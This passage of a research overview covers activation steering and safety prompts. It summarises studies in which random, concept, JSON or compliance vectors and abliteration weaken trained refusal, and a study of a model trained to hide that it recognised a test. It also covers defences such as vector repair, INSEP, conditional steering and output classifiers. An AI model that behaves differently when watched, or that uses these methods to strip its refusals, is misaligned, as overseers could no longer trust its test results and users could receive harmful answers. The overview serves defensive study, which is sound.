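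Steering also made answers less relevant and coherent. Average relevance fell from about 80 with written instructions to 44.0 with steering, and average coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. These averages cover all trials, so a carefully adjusted vector could do less damage.

Steering does not have to continue for the whole answer. Zhu and Zhu tested this with existing steering vectors on four models and five tasks. They steered only one or five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt, and then let the model generate the rest without steering. This often retained much of the effect of steering every token, with less loss of accuracy on general tests.

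In one example, steering a single token made OLMo 3 7B begin with "Sorry" and refuse a request about making a drug. The model may have continued refusing because of the words it had already written. That explanation applies less obviously to mathematics problems, where brief steering affected the format of the final answer after the model had written out its reasoning. Zhu and Zhu do not establish whether the effect persists in the model's internal state, through the text it generates, or both.

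Written prompts did better than steering on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box, but steering did better on safety and on giving the final answer as plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models tend to box mathematical answers, so the plain-text instruction goes against this tendency. Steering may have an advantage when the desired behaviour conflicts with the model's default.

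An early change can influence a whole answer, which is encouraging for cancelling a prompt. But the safety steering in these tests encouraged refusal and did not have to overcome a safety prompt. If a safety prompt were in the context, every new token could attend to it after the steering stopped, so a model might begin to answer and then refuse.

### Steering against signs of a test

A model may behave better when it detects a safety test than it would in ordinary use. AI developers already try to cancel this effect of context by steering the model away from representing the situation as a test and measuring what changes.

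In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it took a prompt to be an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning the evaluation in words. They compared a steering vector with a sentence in the system prompt stating that the interaction was not an evaluation. The table gives the share of answers with the symbol.

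| Test | No intervention | Sentence in prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7% | 0.1% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 0.5% | 79.1% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2% | 0.9% | 37.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| WildChat (ordinary conversations) | 14.8% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The sentence almost eliminated the symbol on every test, whereas steering did so only where the symbol was already uncommon. In log-odds, however, the vector affected MMLU slightly more than HarmBench. The fall from 99.7% to 90.6% on MMLU is a change of about 3.5, compared with 3.3 for HarmBench. Nearly every MMLU answer had the symbol before steering, so a similar change in log-odds still left it in most of them. The vector's effect varied between tests, and the change for BBH was only about 1.0.

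Donnelly and colleagues also tried a sentence stating that the model was in deployment, meaning ordinary use, but the symbol still appeared in 98.3% of MMLU answers. They point out that an interaction can be both an evaluation and part of a deployment. Wordings that seem to have the same purpose can evidently have very different effects.

In an earlier experiment, Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it believed it was being tested. Steering the model's activations towards deployment made it add fewer hints. In both experiments, the researchers could measure recognition because they had trained the model to show a visible sign of it, which ordinary models don't have.

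Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes steering an early version of the model. Anthropic computed three vectors from pairs of similar prompts. The pairs for the first vector differed in whether an agent recognised a test, those for the second in whether outputs were monitored, and those for the third in whether an agent behaved differently when observed. As a control, Anthropic made vectors from pairs on unrelated subjects, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station.

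Suppressing the three test-related vectors made the model mention evaluation less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The largest increase was in cooperation with misuse. The model went along with harmful system prompts slightly more often, and its deception scores rose a little. Its rate of misaligned behaviour was still lower than those of unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

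The control vectors make it less likely that general disruption caused the increase, but they don't rule out overlap between a test-related vector and a refusal vector. Such overlap is plausible because *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that it can cause steering for another purpose to weaken safety. In that case, the model could have helped with misuse because it refused less readily, even if it still represented the conversation as a test.

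A researcher can delete a safety prompt and see exactly how the model behaves without it. This comparison isn't available for a model's suspicion that it is being tested, because the signs of a test are often part of the task itself, such as the multiple-choice format of an exam question.

### The missing experiment

A limited search found no published experiment that kept a safety prompt in place, subtracted the mean shift that same prompt causes in activations, and compared the result with the same model without the prompt. It also found no study that repeated Arditi and colleagues' comparison across system prompts on newer models.

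*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) describes a related intervention that replaces the activation a model computes for one prompt with its activation for a paraphrase, so that the two match exactly at that point. This does not test a single fixed vector, because the model must be run on the paraphrase for every input.

A proper test would need a model whose behaviour depends on its safety prompt, such as Openchat-3.5 rather than Llama-2's chat version. The researcher would estimate the vector on one set of requests and test it on others, which should include harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and unrelated tasks such as arithmetic.

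The comparison also needs a control for general weakening of refusal, such as subtracting a general refusal vector scaled to produce the same refusal rate on harmful requests. Subtracting the safety prompt's vector from a model without the prompt would not work as a control. If the prompt adds the same vector to every request and that vector promotes refusal, subtracting even a perfect estimate of it would lower refusals in the unprompted model. The invented results below show why requests other than the harmful ones matter.

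| Measure | No prompt | Prompt | Prompt minus mean shift | Prompt minus refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 40% | 90% | 41% | 41% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused | 10% | 30% | 11% | 2% |
| Arithmetic answered correctly | 80% | 76% | 80% | 71% |

Both vectors appear to cancel the prompt when judged by harmful requests alone, but only the mean shift restores the model's unprompted behaviour on the other two measures. The totals could match even if the model decides differently on individual requests, so the researcher would have to compare the decisions request by request. If the model samples its answers randomly, two unprompted runs will also disagree on some requests, and their rate of disagreement is a realistic standard for the subtraction.

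Some of the shift that the vector captures may come from having any extra text before the request. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that activations changed most when they replaced an irrelevant prompt with a relevant one, and least when they replaced one specific question with another about the same attribute. A second baseline, using a neutral prompt of the same length as the safety prompt, would show how much of the shift comes from the safety instructions themselves.

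Even if the subtraction failed, the pattern of errors would be informative. If the model refused too many harmful requests and too few harmless ones, that would suggest that the prompt acts more strongly on harmful requests. Fitting an affine map to the same data could then show whether a regular stretching of the activations explains the difference.

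## Who could cancel a safety prompt this way, and what protects against it?

Subtracting a safety prompt's vector would help only the few people who can change a model's activations but can't delete the prompt.

### Access to the prompt and access to the activations

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it with any text they like. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* gives results both with and without a system prompt because attackers with full access "can easily exclude the system prompt". Subtracting the prompt's influence from the activations would at best approximate leaving the prompt out. People with the weights can also retrain or edit the model to weaken refusals that don't depend on a prompt.

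A user of a hosted chatbot can't subtract a chosen vector from the model's activations. The company adds the safety prompt on its own servers, and the user can only write text. The wording of that text can still move activations, sometimes against the refusal direction.

Subtraction could matter more to someone with the weights if the developer has trained the prompt's effect into them, because there is then no text to delete. Context distillation does this by training a model to respond without a prompt as it used to respond with one. But the usual way of estimating the vector then stops working well, because it compares runs with and without the prompt, and the trained model behaves much the same in both. The estimate would have to come from an earlier version of the model, and the training may have changed the activations too much for that vector to fit. Since the prompt's effect is now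 part of the model's trained behaviour, defending it means defending trained refusal.

### Services that let users steer

The remaining case is a service in which one party writes the safety prompt and another controls the steering. Some services have offered steering, though mostly for research. *Steering*, a documentation page from the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, explains how users can steer open models that the site runs, with vectors from its library or vectors they upload. Users add a vector by setting a positive strength and subtract it by setting a negative one. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so the site makes steering easier but adds little to what people could already do on their own computers.

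The interpretability company Goodfire offered steering to developers through an API. Its 2024 article *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* suggested that an app could give users sliders for their communication preferences. In such an app, the developer would write the safety prompt and users would change the activations. Goodfire deprecated its demonstration interface and API in February 2026.

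The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future* describes an earlier trial that gave interested developers access to some of Claude's internal features. Steering has not become a standard control in the main commercial products. The blogger Goedecke notes that ChatGPT and Claude Code have no steering panel, and suggests that large AI companies have little need for one because they can train a model to behave as they want.

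### Harmless vectors that weaken refusal

Deployers who steer a model for other reasons are more likely than attackers to weaken a safety prompt through activations. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage a vector can do when it isn't designed to affect safety. They added vectors pointing in random directions to the models' activations, and used 100 harmful requests that the models never complied with when unsteered.

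The rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. The average rate over 1,000 random vectors and all the requests was 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The language model that graded the answers counted gibberish as safe, so incoherent text doesn't explain the increase. People checked 100 answers that the grader had marked harmful and agreed with it on 94.

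The researchers then tried vectors for recognisable concepts. These came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. On Llama-3.1-8B, the concept vectors also produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time. Of the 1,000 vectors, 817 made the model answer at least one harmful request. The most damaging vector, which represented verbs that express possibility, worked on 35 of the 100 requests.

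Screening vectors would be difficult. A vector that broke refusals in one category of harm often failed in others, so testing vectors on a few harmful requests could easily miss a dangerous one. A test of general ability could also miss it, since Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than 1% at the steering strength that Korznikov and colleagues used for the full set of requests.

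In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two vectors that a developer might want. The compliance vector made models refuse fewer harmless requests, and the JSON vector made them answer in JSON, a structured data format. They computed the compliance vector from harmless questions paired with refusing and complying answers, and the JSON vector as the average prompt shift of an instruction to use JSON. They then gave each model 400 undisguised harmful requests. The table gives the share that received harmful answers.

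| Model | No steering | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0% | 20.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.2% | 15.5% | 25.5% |

The benefits were sometimes small by comparison. For Llama-3-8B, the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON outputs from 63% to 69% but made harmful answers ten times as common. The compliance vector lowered refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0% for that model and from 18% to 1% for Gemma-7B.

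The measured damage depends on the test. On a second set of harmful requests, Xiong and colleagues counted refusals instead of harmful answers. The JSON vector lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate by only 2 percentage points, from 25% to 23%, and Gemma-7B's by 15 points, from 85% to 70%. Refusal rates fell for every model and vector, but a developer who ran only the second test on Llama-3-8B might have considered the JSON vector safe.

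### Overlap with the refusal direction

A steering vector could weaken refusal by pointing against the refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested this with vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. The change was usually under 15 points for plain harmful requests, but often exceeded 30 when the requests also contained simple wording meant to get past refusals.

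The vectors that raised the attack success rate generally pointed against the refusal direction, and those that lowered the rate generally pointed along it. In one type of test, the correlation between a vector's alignment with the refusal direction and its effect on attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 for five of the six models. The smallest model showed almost no relation in that test but a strong one in the other two. Alignment with the refusal direction also predicted how often models wrongly refused harmless requests. For example, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which pointed along the refusal direction, made Qwen models refuse many more of these requests.

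But removing the part of each vector along the refusal direction reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. If that part had caused the whole change, removing it should have nearly eliminated the change. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that the vectors also affect other directions involved in safety, or that later layers rebuild the removed part.

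Korznikov and colleagues found even less evidence of overlap. The 30 most damaging concept vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with the refusal direction, which means they were nearly at right angles to it, as a random vector would be. Both studies can be right if some behaviour vectors push directly against refusal, while random vectors and many concept vectors disrupt the processing that leads to refusal.

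For the same reason, a random vector that makes a model less safe is unlikely to do it by cancelling a safety prompt's shift in activations, though a vector for a friendly or compliant tone is more likely to work that way.

Xiong and colleagues point to another mechanism. Steering changed the models' word probabilities most at the first few tokens of the answer. A refusal usually starts with something like "I can't", but a JSON answer starts with a bracket, and a model that has begun filling in the JSON may continue. They also found that steering moved about 60% of harmful requests to the harmless side of a line in a two-dimensional plot of the activations. This is weaker evidence, because the plotting method distorts distances. Testing a written request for JSON alongside the vector would help show how much of the damage comes from the format itself.

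### Testing the vector and the prompt together

These audits measured the loss of refusal behavior that models had learned in training. Korznikov and colleagues mention no system prompt, and neither Li, Fastowski and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues mention a safety prompt in describing their main experiments. A safety prompt might restore some of the lost refusal, or the vector might weaken the prompt's effect too.

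The four-run comparison for interactions would show whether the vector disables the prompt or only offsets its effect. Suppose the model refuses 40% of harmful requests with neither the prompt nor the vector, 90% with the prompt alone, and 20% with the vector alone. If the two effects add up in log-odds, it should refuse about 77% with both. The prompt would still be working as well as before, with the vector offsetting part of its effect. If the model refuses only 25% with both, the vector has nearly disabled the prompt, which now raises refusals by 5 percentage points instead of 50.

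Testing only the finished product would miss this difference, which affects how to fix the problem. A firmer prompt might compensate for an offset of the first kind, but it would probably do little if the model has stopped responding to the prompt. The deployer would also need to test harmless requests, since a firmer prompt could cause unnecessary refusals.

Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model before release and again whenever the vector, its strength or the place where it acts changes. The same reasoning supports retesting when the safety prompt changes. Outsiders are poorly placed to do this testing. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues that auditors who see only a system's outputs may detect a change in behaviour but cannot tell whether steering caused it. A weaker prompt or a new version of the model could cause the same change.

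### Repairing a steering vector

A deployer who finds that a vector weakens refusal may be able to repair the vector. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, looked for a single direction to remove from a steering vector to restore safety. This is directional ablation applied to the steering vector instead of the model's activations. They learned the direction by training rather than using the refusal direction. The training rewarded refusals of harmful requests, on the condition that the steering keep nearly its original effect and that refusals of harmless requests not increase.

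The method was tested on vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table averages attack success rates over several kinds of attack, including some left out of training.

| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
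| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction brought the rate below its unsteered level in both Qwen models and close to it in Llama. Removing the standard refusal direction helped much less, as in the earlier audit. Some risk remains that is not visible in the averages: in the worst case for Llama, the rate was 4.7% without steering, 51.2% with the original vector and 8.3% with the repaired one.

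Li and Kasneci chose the three behaviours because they respond well to steering, so the method may work less well for others. The method is also designed to restore the unsteered model's refusals, and doing so doesn't necessarily restore the effect of a safety prompt. A deployer could include the prompt in both the steered and unsteered training runs, so that the repaired vector would have to preserve the refusals the prompt adds.

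### Protecting refusal against deliberate removal

Repairing a vector helps a deployer who wants the model to stay safe, but it doesn't stop someone who has the weights from deliberately removing refusal. In a common method called abliteration, they estimate the refusal direction and edit the weights so that the model can no longer write to it.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, developed a defence that makes this direction hard to estimate usefully. They train the model so that its activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap along the difference between their averages. For each request, let p be the activation's component along that direction. The training lowers

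d = (mean p for harmful − mean p for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless).

If the means are 4 and 1 and each variance is 0.5, then d = 9. If training moves the means to 2.6 and 2.4 without changing the variances, d falls to 0.04. The model can't lower d just by shrinking its activations, because the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink by the same factor.

Making the two groups overlap could easily leave the model unable to tell them apart, and so unable to refuse the right requests. LEACE would have this problem if used to erase refusal. INSEP therefore adds training terms that preserve the model's original refusals of harmful requests and its answers to harmless ones. Another term trains it to refuse even after an answer has begun with words of agreement. At each step, INSEP recomputes the direction and picks the requests that are still easiest to separate.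 The model then has to base its refusals on something that remains after the estimated direction is removed.

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks, four of which edited the weights. A model that produces gibberish gives no harmful answers, so they scored usefulness as well:

score = (1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and 1 − over-refusal) × (share of MMLU accuracy kept).

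Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, directness is the share that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Because the formula uses the lowest of the three, good grammar can't make up for evasive answers.

INSEP's average score was 0.799, compared with 0.563 for the next best defence and 0.469 for the undefended models. It scored highest on all eight models, although on Mistral-7B it scored only 0.629, just ahead of another defence at 0.614. On Qwen2.5-7B, removing the refusal direction gave a harm score of 0.80 without a defence and 0.05 with INSEP. The most effective attack on the INSEP version, an automated search for the best edit, reached a harm score of 0.17.

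The measured side effects on that model were small. Over-refusal rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, and MMLU accuracy hardly changed. Some rival defences had lower harm scores on particular models, but only by making those models much worse. One nearly eliminated harmful answers in a small Llama model but made it refuse 86% of harmless requests.

Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against retraining on harmful examples, or against an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model. The attackers' example requests also largely overlapped with those used to train INSEP, though the defence still worked when the attacker used a separate set. The paper describes INSEP as making attacks that depend on estimating a direction harder, not as protection against every attacker.

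An older approach, used by ReFAT, ART and DeepRefusal, leaves the two kinds of request separable but trains the model to keep refusing after someone removes the estimated direction. Brugere and colleagues say these methods are weak because an attacker can estimate a new direction from other requests or another part of the model. In their tests, ART averaged 0.556 and ReFAT averaged 0.391, below the score for undefended models. ART was proposed as an addition to another defence, so testing it alone may have put it at a disadvantage.

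All of these methods protect refusals that the model learned in training, but not the rules that a safety prompt adds. INSEP's training preserves the released model's refusals, but someone could still subtract the vector of a prompt that a deployer adds later, though robust trained refusal would limit the harm. To protect the prompt's rules in a similar way, a developer would first have to train them into the weights.

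### Steering only some requests

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every request, which is partly why a vector for tone or format can also affect how the model responds to harmful requests. Conditional steering adds the vector only when an input meets a set condition. Goodfire's article on feature steering describes a customer service agent that offers larger discounts when the model detects an angry customer. A deployer could similarly switch off a tone vector whenever a detector marks a request as harmful.

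Developers can also use conditional steering to strengthen refusal. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a linear classifier uses the activations to estimate, once per prompt, the probability that the request is harmful. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the system changes the activations to encourage refusal throughout the answer. Otherwise the model runs normally. The researchers didn't check each new token, because text that follows a flagged prompt also tends to look harmful, and repeated triggering would push every answer towards refusal.

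They trained the classifier on harmful and harmless requests, and put some of each inside wording typical of attempts to get past refusals. The classifier therefore had to respond to the request itself, since the same kind of wording appeared around both. The defence assumes an attacker who can write any prompt, including one designed to mislead the detector, but can't alter the detector or the weights. It offers no protection against someone who controls the activations.

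A deployer's own vector could also mislead such a detector. If the detector's score is w·h, adding a vector s to the activations changes the score by w·s, which might be enough to make a harmful request look harmless. Running the detector on the activations before steering avoids this. INSEP could also interfere with a simple detector, because it reduces the difference between harmful and harmless requests that the detector might rely on. A developer using both would have to check that the detector still works on the INSEP-trained model.

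A cap is another way to leave most inputs unchanged. Neuronpedia offers one that stops activations from going beyond a chosen value along a vector, and uses it to keep a model in its usual assistant persona. With a cap of 5, a component of 3 stays at 3 and a component of 9 falls to 5. Subtracting 4 would also turn the 9 into 5, but it would lower the 3 to −1.

### Safeguards outside the model

A separate classifier can check the user's request before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user. The classifier computes its own activations from the text, so steering the main model does not change how the classifier works. An output classifier can catch a harmful answer whether the cause was a weak prompt, a badly chosen vector or a cleverly worded request. Mistral's advice to replace its safety prompt with separate moderation tools follows this approach.

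Such a classifier still misses some harmful answers, and steering can increase the number it misses. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, the compliance vector raised Llama-3-8B's harmful answers from 8 to 154 out of 400. A classifier that caught 95% of harmful answers in both cases would miss an average of 0.4 without steering and 7.7 with it.

Several safeguards failed together in Goodfire's steering service. *Our Approach to Safety* describes removing features linked to harmful content, filtering users' inputs and the model's outputs, and letting researchers use the removed features only on request. Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless obtained harmful answers through the company's public API by steering with a feature for "brand identity" at the default settings. Removing features with harmful names could not have prevented this, because this feature's name was harmless. The filters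 evidently didn't stop these answers either. Some opened with a disclaimer or presented the content as fiction, which may have made them harder to recognise as harmful.

Brugere and colleagues list further protections for hosted models, including limits on the number of requests, monitoring, and revoking a user's access. A service that offers steering could also record which vectors its users apply and compare them with the shift caused by its safety prompt. None of these protections stop someone who runs an open model on their own computer, since they can leave out both the classifier and the prompt.
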